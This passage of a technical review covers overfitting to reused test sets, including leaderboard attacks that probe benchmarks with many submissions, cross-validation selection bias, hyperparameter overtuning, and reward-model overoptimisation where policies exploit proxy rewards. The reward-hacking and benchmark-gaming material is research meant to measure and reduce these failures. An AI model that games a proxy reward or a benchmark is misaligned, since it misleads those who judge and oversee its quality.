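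With few cases, the Ladder can fail badly. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated 120 cases with 1,000 features, none related to the outcome, and used about a third of the cases for the leaderboard. Their attacker submitted a model for each feature, noted which one last improved the published score, then tried that feature with each of the others, and kept adding features in the same way. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the leaderboard showed a mean squared error of about 0.4, when it should have been about 1, no better than guessing the average. Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose publishing an average over random resamples of the leaderboard cases instead of the exact score, which makes it harder to see which features helped.

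Hardt found that an entrant who is sure of some labels can also exploit the Ladder by answering them wrongly on purpose and then correcting a few at a time, so that random guesses on the other cases keep setting records and earning feedback. He proved that the Ladder, or any method that publishes values close to the measured score, can't guarantee an error that shrinks faster than about n^(−1/3). His Shaky Ladder adds noise to both the comparison and the published score, and its error shrinks as n^(−0.4), apart from logarithmic factors. In his simulations, the majority attack was mostly neutralised by noise about three times as large as the sampling error, which is 2.4 percentage points on 4,000 cases but about 38 on 16.

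### Counting the possible answers

The argument behind the Ladder works for any search that receives limited information. Imagine writing down every sequence of answers that the test set could give, and running the search on each sequence without looking at the test cases. If there are N sequences, the search can end in at most N candidates, and all of them are fixed before anyone sees the data. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each one, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of their errors are at most

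ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)).

If b bits are enough to describe the answers, then N is at most 2^b. Dwork and colleagues applied this description-length bound to adaptive analysis in 2015.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use it for a one-bit version of the Ladder. After each submission, the searcher learns only whether it beat the best so far. The first submission always does. At the j-th improvement, the only other information is which of the remaining T − 1 queries produced the other j − 1 improvements, so

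N_j = (T − 1 choose j − 1).

Bertran and colleagues allow at most 50 queries and 7 improvements on 5,000 cases, and split a 5% risk of error equally among the improvements, so δ_j = 0.05/7. For the first improvement, N₁ = 1 and the interval's half-width is √(ln 280 / 10,000), or 2.4 percentage points. For the seventh, N₇ is about 14 million and the half-width is 4.7 points. If the number of improvements were unlimited, there would be 2^49 possible sequences of answers and the final half-width would be about 6.1 points. If the search received exact scores, each answer could take 5,001 values and the half-width would be about 20 points by the same argument.

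With 16 cases, the smallest selection sets in Hu and Tang's experiments, the half-width for the first improvement is √(ln 280 / 32), or about 42 points. A measured accuracy of 75% would then be compatible with any true accuracy from 33% to 100%, so the guarantee is useless. Most of that width comes from the small sample, since even a single candidate fixed in advance would have a half-width of 34 points. For the seventh improvement the half-width is 83 points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 4,400 cases. Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for right-or-wrong scores, which cuts the width by up to half when accuracy is far from 50%, but 16 cases are still too few.

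The team has to set the numbers of queries and improvements before the search begins. The proof also assumes no leakage, so it fails if a language model saw the test cases in training. Like any check that keeps the same scorer, the bound does not protect against a flawed proxy.

The same formula can also apply to a rule that a short prompt fully describes, if another model rebuilds the rule from that prompt without seeing the test cases. For a 32-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 test cases, the half-width is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely when real prompts come from a far smaller set.

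### Several notions of best

The Ladder works because a single ranking can have only a limited number of clear new records. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks with several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks, that users may weight as they like. At each step the benchmark reports only the best score so far under the requested weighting.

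Suppose three models have losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria, and arrive in that order. With equal weights, the second beats the first by 0.1. If a user then puts all the weight on the second criterion, the third model beats both others by at least 0.3. More criteria allow longer sequences of new winners, and each new winner reveals a little more about the benchmark's cases.

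Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed accuracy and any fixed number of criteria, the number of test cases needed in the worst case grows as log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is itself of order log k, the number of test cases needed grows as √k, the same rate as for arbitrary adaptive queries. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. The √k growth remains even if the benchmark reports only the winner, without a score. It is largely avoided if users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, because the number of criteria must then be of order k before the number of test cases needed reaches √k.

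They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule that sent each question to one of two existing models, and the final submission took a majority vote among the rules that had done well. They submitted 2,048 rules on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. When the benchmark revealed a submission's overall score only if it set a new record, the final rule ranked first on the reused questions in an average of 48.5% of trials. When the benchmark revealed a submission's task scores whenever no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task, the average was 95.2%. The final rule never ranked first on the held-out questions.

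### What ordinary researchers do

These attackers deliberately exploit the test set by submitting random answers, which most researchers don't do. The bounds give the largest error any strategy could cause, so they don't measure the error that ordinary research produces. Retests of public benchmarks have generally found less overfitting than the bounds allow.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model is well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder algorithm by hand. Bertran and colleagues propose that successful methods can usually be described in a few words, which leaves little room to encode details of the test set. They also review the explanations that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so there are fewer different candidates than submissions, and that tasks with many possible labels are harder to overfit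 than yes-or-no tasks.

Allouah and Duchi's result weakens the first explanation when developers follow many task scores at once, but they leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. To find out, someone would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and check whether the resulting gains persist on fresh samples.

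## Experiments on tuning classifiers and decision rules with few cases

Controlled experiments can show how much error ordinary tuning causes. Some of the clearest come from cancer research in the early 2000s, when laboratories could measure the activity of thousands of genes in each tissue sample but seldom had more than 100 samples.

### Choosing genes before the test

When researchers have few cases, they are reluctant to set any aside for testing, so they use cross-validation. They split the cases into, say, ten parts, train a rule on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part once. The average error estimates how well a rule trained on nearly all the cases will do. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each part is a single case.

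A cross-validated error estimate is fair only if the held-out samples played no role in building the rule. Many researchers broke this condition by using all the samples to pick the genes that best separated the classes, then cross-validating only the training that followed. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured the effect on two public data sets. One had 62 colon samples (40 tumours and 22 normal tissues) with 2,000 genes, and the other had 72 samples of two kinds of leukaemia with 7,129 genes. With genes selected on all the samples, a linear rule based on three genes had a leave-one-out error of 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data. When they repeated the gene selection inside every round of cross-validation, the estimated errors were about 15% and 5%.

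They also tested a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. They chose genes and trained it on 31 colon samples, tested it on the other 31, and averaged the test error over 50 random splits. The lowest test error was 17.5%, with 26 genes. Cross-validation that repeated the gene selection in each fold gave estimates close to these test errors.

Ambroise and McLachlan then shuffled the labels in the colon data 20 times, so that the genes carried no information about them. When they selected genes outside the cross-validation, the average error was close to zero with 128 genes and roughly 10% with eight. When they selected genes inside it, the error was 40 to 45%, about what guessing would give. Among 2,000 genes, some will match any labelling of 62 samples by chance, and selection outside the cross-validation had used the test case to pick them.

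The bias also depends on how hard the cases are to classify. Removing six colon samples with doubtful labels nearly eliminated it, because the remaining samples were easy to classify with almost any choice of genes.

### Tuning on data with no signal

Choosing genes inside each cross-validation round doesn't remove the bias if the researcher also tunes the classifier's settings. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated artificial data sets of 40 samples, 20 in each class, with 6,000 random features that did not differ between classes, so every rule had a true error of 50%.

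One of their classifiers assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average profile, after pulling the two averages together by an amount Δ. They tried values of Δ from 0.01 to 1 and kept the one with the lowest ten-fold cross-validation error. That lowest error averaged 37.8% over at least 1,000 data sets and was below 30% in 18.5% of them. On 20,000 new samples, the chosen classifiers were wrong 50.0% of the time.

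They also tuned two settings of a support vector machine, choosing its three features again in every round, and the lowest error averaged 41.7%. These biases of 8 and 12 points are much smaller than the bias from choosing genes on shuffled labels, probably because trying a few settings gives far fewer chances of a low error by luck than searching thousands of genes.

### Nested cross-validation

Varma and Simon's remedy treats tuning as part of training and repeats all of it without the test case. For the 40 samples and the setting Δ, nested cross-validation works as follows:

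1. Set one sample aside.
2. Run ten-fold cross-validation on the other 39 for every candidate value of Δ, and keep the value with the lowest error.
3. Train a classifier with that value on all 39.
4. Use it to classify the sample that was set aside.
5. Repeat for each of the 40 samples and report the share classified wrongly.

The inner loop chooses the setting, and the outer loop only measures the result. To get a classifier for use, the researcher runs the tuning once more on all 40 samples. Different rounds may choose different values of Δ, so the estimate describes the whole procedure of tuning and training. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same point about cross-validation in general. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* reports that the statistician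 Mervyn Stone had defined the same method before Varma and Simon's paper.

On the data without signal, the nested error estimate averaged 54.2%, so it was no longer optimistic. On data where ten features differed between the classes, it averaged 35.3% for the support vector machine, against a true error of 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute this slight pessimism to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't explain the result without signal, where the true error is 50% at any sample size. A likelier cause is that removing a sample leaves 19 in its class and 20 in the other. The average of 19 samples is slightly noisier and so tends to lie farther from any new sample, which biases the classifier against the removed sample's class.

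*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* repeated the test on noise at several sample sizes. Nested cross-validation and a plain split into training and test cases both gave chance-level accuracy at every size, while methods that pooled the training and test data overestimated accuracy.

Nested cross-validation takes much more computing time. With 20 candidate values of Δ, ordinary ten-fold cross-validation trains 200 classifiers, and the nested version trains about 8,000. Nesting corrects only the reported error, because the final rule is the same one that ordinary tuning would have chosen. The correction also covers only the choices made inside the inner loop. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, which tried ten classification methods on gene data, separates the bias from tuning each method from the bias from reporting the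 best of the ten. A researcher who runs nested cross-validation on ten methods and publishes the lowest error reintroduces the winner's curse, unless the inner loop also chose the method.

### When tuning makes the rule worse

Tuning on a small sample can also make the rule itself worse. Cawley and Talbot studied this with kernel ridge regression, which classifies a new case by comparing it with the training cases and giving more weight to similar ones. The simple version has one setting for how quickly similarity fades with distance and another for how strongly to penalise large coefficients. A flexible version has a separate distance setting for each feature, so it can learn to ignore useless ones.

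On their artificial problem, the best achievable error was 12.38%. The flexible version reached 12.50% when they trained it on 4,096 cases and tuned it on the true error, so the model could get close to the best achievable error. They then drew 1,000 training sets of 64 cases each and tuned the settings by four-fold cross-validation. The average cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the average true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

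They explain the rise by splitting the error of the selection criterion into two parts. If G is the true error at some setting and g is its estimate from a sample, then

E[(g − G)²] = (E[g] − G)² + E[(g − E[g])²].

The expected squared error of a selection criterion is its squared bias plus its variance. Researchers often recommend a criterion because it is unbiased, but a bias shared by every setting doesn't affect which setting is chosen. Variance affects the choice because it moves the criterion's minimum to a different setting in each sample. A biased criterion with little variance can therefore choose better than an unbiased one with high variance.

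Cawley and Talbot trained classifiers on a fixed set of 256 cases using a grid of settings, then scored each setting on 100 different validation sets of 64 cases. Averaged over the 100 sets, the scores closely matched the true errors, so the validation score was a nearly unbiased estimate. But the settings that scored best on individual sets ranged from severely underfitting to severely overfitting. With 256 validation cases, the chosen settings were much closer to the best ones.

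They then compared the simple and flexible versions on 13 benchmark data sets with 140 to 1,300 training cases, mostly over 100 random splits. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with ideal settings it could never do worse. In practice the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the data sets, and the flexible one was significantly better only on *image*, the largest. These are five of the 13:

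| Data set | Training cases | Features | Test error, simple | Test error, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 170 | 13 | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| ringnorm | 400 | 20 | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| waveform | 400 | 21 | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| german | 700 | 20 | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| image | 1,300 | 18 | 3.0% | 2.2% |

On the heart data, the flexible version's selection score was 13% better than the simple version's, but its test error was 6 percentage points higher. Three algorithms, each with only a few settings and tuned separately on every split, had errors between 16.7% and 16.8% on the same data. So the number of settings mattered far more there than the choice of algorithm. This wasn't true on *ringnorm*, where one of the three algorithms had an error of 4.4% and the others about 1.6%.

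Biased testing can also make similar algorithms look different. When Cawley and Talbot tuned kernel ridge regression once on all the data before cross-validating it, the reported error was too low on all 13 data sets, by 0.02 to 1.19 points, even though they tuned only two settings. The largest bias was on breast cancer data, where the three algorithms differed by only about 0.2 points. In another common protocol, researchers tune on the first five splits and use the median settings for every split. Kernel ridge regression tested this way appeared significantly better than the two other algorithms tested properly, although a fair test of all three had found almost no difference.

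### How often tuning ends below its starting point

Machine-learning researchers call settings of this kind hyperparameters. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs that had recorded both a validation score and a test score for every configuration. At any point in a run, one configuration leads on the validation score. Overtuning occurs when the final leader has a higher test error than an earlier leader had. To compare runs, they divide the loss by the largest improvement that any leader achieved:

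relative overtuning = (final test error − lowest test error of any leader) / (first test error − lowest test error of any leader).

If a run starts with an error of 20%, reaches 16% and ends at 17%, its relative overtuning is 0.25. A value above 1 means the run ended worse than the default or the first configuration tried.

About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had an overtuning value below 0.1. About 10% had a value above 1, which means tuning made the model worse. One collection showed almost no overtuning, but in two others more than half the runs had some, and over 15% ended with a worse model than they started with.

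These shares leave out the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved on the starting configuration by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were excluded because the ratio is unstable when the denominator is close to zero. If the starting configuration was the best and the search moved away from it, some of those runs must have ended worse than they began. The share among all runs could therefore be higher or lower than 10%. The ratio can also make a small loss look serious. A run that could have gained 0.2 points but ended 0.1 points below its start has a value of 1.5.

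Schneider and colleagues looked for causes of overtuning in 14,400 runs from one collection. Each run tried 500 random configurations on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 cases, and a separate set of 5,000 cases provided the test score. The odds of any overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 cases as with 500. Five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds by about 40% compared with a single validation split. CatBoost, a version of gradient-boosted trees, had five times the odds of a penalised linear model. Longer searches raised the odds at first, but the effect levelled off.

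Stopping the search early reduced overtuning only slightly, perhaps because it can also prevent the search from finding better configurations. Schneider and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of 118 data sets by Julien-Charles Lévesque, in which another remedy, keeping a separate set of cases for the final choice, led to worse models because it left fewer cases for the search.

### Equal weights against fitted weights

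If tuning is this unreliable with few cases, a rule with nothing to tune might do better. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) tests this on predictions about students and psychiatric patients. The rule puts all predictors on a common scale, uses prior knowledge to set whether a high value of each is good or bad, and adds them up with equal weights. The paper compares it with regression, which finds the weights that best fit the data. The table gives the correlation between each rule's predictions and the real outcomes.

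| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression, same cases | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

On the two groups of students, regression fitted the data better than equal weights but predicted new cases worse. The gap of 0.03 for grades is small enough to be due to chance. On the 861 patients, regression was clearly better, and its accuracy did not drop on new cases. Dawes concludes that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they beat equal ones. The weights for faculty ratings were fitted on half of the 111 students, or about 18 cases per predictor, which is within that range.

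Equal weights do well partly because the exact weights often matter little. If X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. The direction of each predictor matters much more, and in Dawes's comparisons, people who knew the subject chose it.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999), in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, ran a similar comparison on 20 data sets. The task was to say which of two things ranked higher on some measure, such as which of two cities had more homelessness. Regression fitted the known cases best, but on new ones it was right 68% of the time, against 69% for equal weights and 71% for take-the-best, a rule that uses only the most reliable cue that distinguishes the two options. These differences are small, so the comparison mainly shows that regression's better fit gave it no advantage on new cases. Take-the-best also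 involves fitting, since it has to learn from the data which cues are most reliable.

Investors face the same choice when they divide money among assets. The standard method, mean-variance optimisation, estimates each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then calculates the portfolio that best balances return and risk. The simple rule puts an equal share of the money in each asset. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the simple rule with 14 optimising models on seven data sets. No model was consistently better than the simple rule in Sharpe ratio, in the certain return that an investor would accept in place of the risky one, or in the amount of trading required. They calculated that, with returns like those of American stocks, the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the simple rule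 with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

The method needs so much data because, with 25 assets, it must estimate 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances. *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* (2020) names errors in the average returns as one reason for the poor results. If an asset's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an estimate of its average return from ten years of data has a standard error of about 6 points. The optimiser then puts the most money into assets whose returns it has overestimated, which is another form of the winner's curse.

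### When fitting pays

A simple rule predicts better than a fitted one when estimating the weights adds more error than assuming them. Suppose an outcome with a variance of 1 depends on ten uncorrelated predictors, each also with a variance of 1. Five have a true weight of 0.1 and five have a true weight of 0.2, which leaves a noise variance of 0.75. With n cases, each fitted weight has a sampling variance of about 0.75/n, so fitting all ten adds about 7.5/n to the average squared error of new predictions.

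Equal weights require estimating only their common size, which adds 0.75/n to the error. But every weight is then wrong by 0.05, which adds another 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 however much data there is. The two rules have the same error at 270 cases.

An analyst can also fit the weights and then shrink them partway toward their average. The last column shows the added error with the best amount of shrinkage. With 90 cases, the best amount keeps 25% of each weight's difference from the average. It keeps 50% with 270 cases and 76% with 861.

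| Cases | Fitted weights | Equal weights | Shrunken weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.083 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| 270 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| 861 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.007 |

The experiments agree that enough data can reverse the advantage of simple rules on small samples, so that advantage is not a general argument against fitting. Regression did better on Dawes's 861 patients, and Cawley and Talbot's flexible classifier did better on the data set with 1,300 training cases. There is also evidence that penalizing extreme settings helps when data are scarce. In a 2007 study, Cawley and Talbot added such a penalty to the selection criterion, and this reduced the overfitting to some extent.

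As with shrunken scores, though, the right amount of shrinkage is hard to estimate from few cases. Several of the 14 portfolio models that DeMiguel and colleagues tested were designed to reduce estimation error, and they didn't consistently beat equal shares either. But as *1/N and long run optimal portfolios* points out, this comparison assumes an investor who looks one month ahead and cares only about the mean and variance of returns, so it doesn't show how much fitting helps someone who invests for many years.

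## Experiments in which a reward model is optimised against a known reference

Researchers tuning a classifier choose among a limited set of features, settings or weights. Training a policy against a reward model allows a much wider range of outcomes, because the policy can produce replies unlike any in the preference data. To measure how much harm the reward model's errors do on those replies, researchers need a second score that they can treat as the truth.

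### A large model in place of human judges

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of such an experiment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the usual way around this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where a large reward model stands in for people:

1. A policy writes two replies to each prompt. The large model, which has 6 billion parameters, scores both, and the higher-scoring reply counts as the preferred one.
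2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from these pairs and serve as proxies.
3. The researchers optimise a policy against one proxy. They use either reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, or best-of-n, which draws n replies and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.
4. The large model scores the resulting replies. Its score is the reference reward, often called the gold reward.

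The labels contain no noise, so any gap between proxy and reference comes from what the proxy failed to learn. The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy's replies averaged zero.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten replies, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a reference reward of 0.48. From 100 replies, it picked one about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a reference reward of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a reference reward of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and a regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

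### How the reference reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measure how far a policy has moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. This is the average of ln(p/p₀) over the new policy's replies, where p and p₀ are a reply's probabilities under the new and starting policies. They plot rewards against d, the square root of the divergence, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. For example, shifting a normal distribution by m standard deviations gives a divergence of m²/2.

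For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Strictly, this is an upper bound, as Wahi notes. The average reference reward R followed a different curve for each method:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a divergence of 4, or about 147 replies.

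| Replies drawn (n) | Distance (d) | Reference reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, drawing 60,000 replies costs about 400 times as much as drawing 147 and loses a third of the gain.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which would be about 20 with the same coefficients. The formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope. Distances can't be compared between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted the reference reward against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

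Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results of an experiment with n up to 60,000 well. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the reference reward peaked higher and at a greater distance. The size of the policy mattered less, though they tried only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

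### Why luck alone does not cause the fall

The winner's curse makes the chosen output's proxy score too high, but it need not make the output worse. In the normal model used earlier, each extra point of proxy score raises the expected true reward by the reliability h², which is always positive. If the true reward and the proxy's independent error both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 outputs has an average proxy score of 2.5 and an average true reward of 1.25. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3, so the true reward and the proxy's overstatement of it both nearly double.

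The reference reward fell in the experiments, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the proxies' errors were not of this kind. They expect most of the fall came from replies outside the range of the training pairs. If longer replies were better in those pairs, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a way to see exactly what a fall requires. They rank all possible outputs by proxy score, from 0 to 1. Under best-of-n, the winner's rank u has density n·u^(n−1), so

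expected true reward = ∫₀¹ q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du,

where q(u) is the average true reward of outputs at rank u. A larger n puts more weight on the top ranks. The true reward can therefore fall only if some outputs near the top are worse, on average, than outputs ranked below them.

Systematic error in the proxy can cause true quality to fall, for example if the proxy scores confident prose highly and the most confident replies are often wrong. So can error that grows as the policy moves away from the training pairs. Even error unrelated to quality can cause a fall if it is occasionally very large. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy measures it perfectly except for a fault that adds 10 points to one reply in 1,000, regardless of quality. If the proxy picks the highest-scoring of 10 replies, the true quality of its pick is on average 1.5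 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 replies, the average is 2.3. With 3,000, a few replies usually get the extra 10 points, the proxy picks one of them, and the average drops to 0.9. With 100,000, about 100 replies get the extra points, the proxy picks the best of those, and the average rises to 2.5.

Khalaf and colleagues list four patterns that the true reward can follow as optimisation increases: improving throughout, rising then falling, falling then rising, or declining throughout. Their main theorem is that the curve changes direction at most once for any bounded, non-negative true reward. This is too broad, because the curve in the example with the fault rises, falls and rises again. Capping quality at five standard deviations and adding a constant would make that example meet both conditions and hardly change the curve's shape. For best-of-n, the result does hold if q(u)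 changes direction at most once. They also call the rise and fall inevitable, although steady improvement is one of their four patterns.

### Reward models trained on few pairs

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, more preference data raised the reference reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

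Collecting more pairs helped more than repeating the same ones. A proxy that gives even odds to every pair has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 pairs reduced the loss on held-out pairs to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 pairs, which takes as many training steps as four passes over 2,000, reduced it to 0.655. The four passes did not change the reference reward, while the larger data set raised it substantially.

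Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, trained proxies on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 preference pairs. Their reference was a larger reward model trained on all 9,600 pairs in the data set.

| Training pairs | Rank correlation with the reference | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 | ± 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 0.33 | ± 0.22 |
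| 4,000 | 0.36 | ± 0.22 |

If the spread is across prompts, as seems likely, the proxy trained on 1,000 pairs ranked replies in roughly the wrong order on about a quarter of the prompts. The gain from 2,000 to 4,000 pairs is small compared with these spreads. The reference had also learned from the proxies' training pairs, so these correlations may be higher than they would be with an independent reference.

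With limited training data, the reference reward of the chosen reply began to fall once n passed 32. The proxies must have been particularly wrong about some of the replies they scored highest, because a low correlation alone would not cause this fall. Under the normal model, the best of 128 is better than the best of 32 even when the correlation is only 0.19.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* gives an example of how that can happen. Three replies have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first reply with the second, but only one of the first with the third. Under the usual preference formula, the third reply has a 0.27 probability of winning that one comparison. If it wins, the reward model can always fit the data better by scoring the third reply further above the first. Each pass over the data therefore widens the gap, and a policy optimised against the reward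 model chooses the third reply, whose true reward is 0.

The paper's remedy is to move the label on each pair toward the model's own prediction after each pass through the data. A pair that appears once has little effect before its label softens, while 1,000 comparisons still determine the score. The paper reports better results than with standard training. It also cites a 2022 finding by Ouyang and colleagues that a reward model's loss on test data can get worse after a single pass. Gao and colleagues trained for four passes without this problem, so the harm from repetition seems to depend on the data and the training settings.

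### Combining several reward models

If the errors of a reward model come partly from chance in training, several models trained separately should make somewhat different errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with groups of five reward models. All five learned from the same pairs and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores:

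- the mean
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores

Suppose the five models give one reply scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another reply 1.8. The first reply has the higher mean, 2.0 to 1.8, but the second has the higher minimum, 1.8 to 1. The variance of the first reply's scores is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its adjusted score is 0, below the second reply's 1.8.

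Human annotators often disagree, so Coste and colleagues also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels wrong. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, the reference reward never fell when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it did fall when they used the mean with noisy labels. The groups improved the final reference reward over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Groups of four and five models performed similarly, but groups of three did noticeably worse.

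The reward models' disagreement during reinforcement learning helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean moved the policy toward replies that only some of the reward models overrated.

Combining models can't remove errors that they all make. If each model's error has variance e² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the mean of k models has an error variance of

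e² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models cuts the variance to 0.6e², and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5e². Taking the lowest score instead doesn't help if all five overrate the same reply.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found shared errors of this kind. Groups of reward models did better than single models, and groups whose models were pretrained separately did better than groups whose models differed only in the final stage of training. But some faults remained because every model in the group had similar error patterns. Coste and colleagues' success in their best-of-n experiments is therefore less reassuring, because their five models shared the same pretraining. The reference reward did improve, but it would not have revealed a fault that the reference shared with all five models.

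Pretraining several models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that need less, such as several scoring layers on one shared model, or a single model made by averaging the weights of several. Members that have more in common are likely to share more errors.

### Stopping early and collecting new labels

Stopping training when the reference reward peaks avoids the harm from over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, developers usually keep the policy close to its starting point by subtracting a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from that point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reference reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the peak, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

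Coste and colleagues found that the penalty worked well with an ensemble. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent a decline, which greatly reduced performance. An ensemble that used the lowest score or the variance penalty needed a weight of only 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance.

The proxy score keeps rising after the true score peaks, so it can't show where the peak is. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best setting from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. If that sample is small, the chosen setting may look best partly by chance. Choosing a single setting may not require many cases, though. Jinnai and colleagues added a bonus to the proxy score for replies similar to the others drawn for the same prompt, and used the reference to choose the size of the bonus. In a later check,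 ten prompts with 128 replies each were enough to find a bonus that beat ordinary best-of-n.

Fresh labels could instead correct the reward model where the policy has moved. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their fitted curve. Suppose developers train a new reward model k times, and the policy moves a distance d/k each time. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

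k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

For the same total distance d, k rounds add βd ln k to the gain from a single round, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The formula can't hold for very large k, because the improvement would grow without limit. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles still help when developers regularly retrain the reward model on new labels.

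### Judges that write their verdicts

Many newer reward models are language models that read two replies and write which is better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, applied the reference-reward design to such judges, using pairs of short stories. Their reference was a model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, where the story with more votes counted as the better one. Its choices matched the votes on 79% of the 1,000 validation pairs. The proxy judges, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on other pairs that the reference had relabelled. Some proxies gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

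The researchers trained the policies with online direct preference optimisation. In this method, the policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the proxy picks one, and training makes that story more likely relative to the other. The researchers then compared snapshots of each policy using Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

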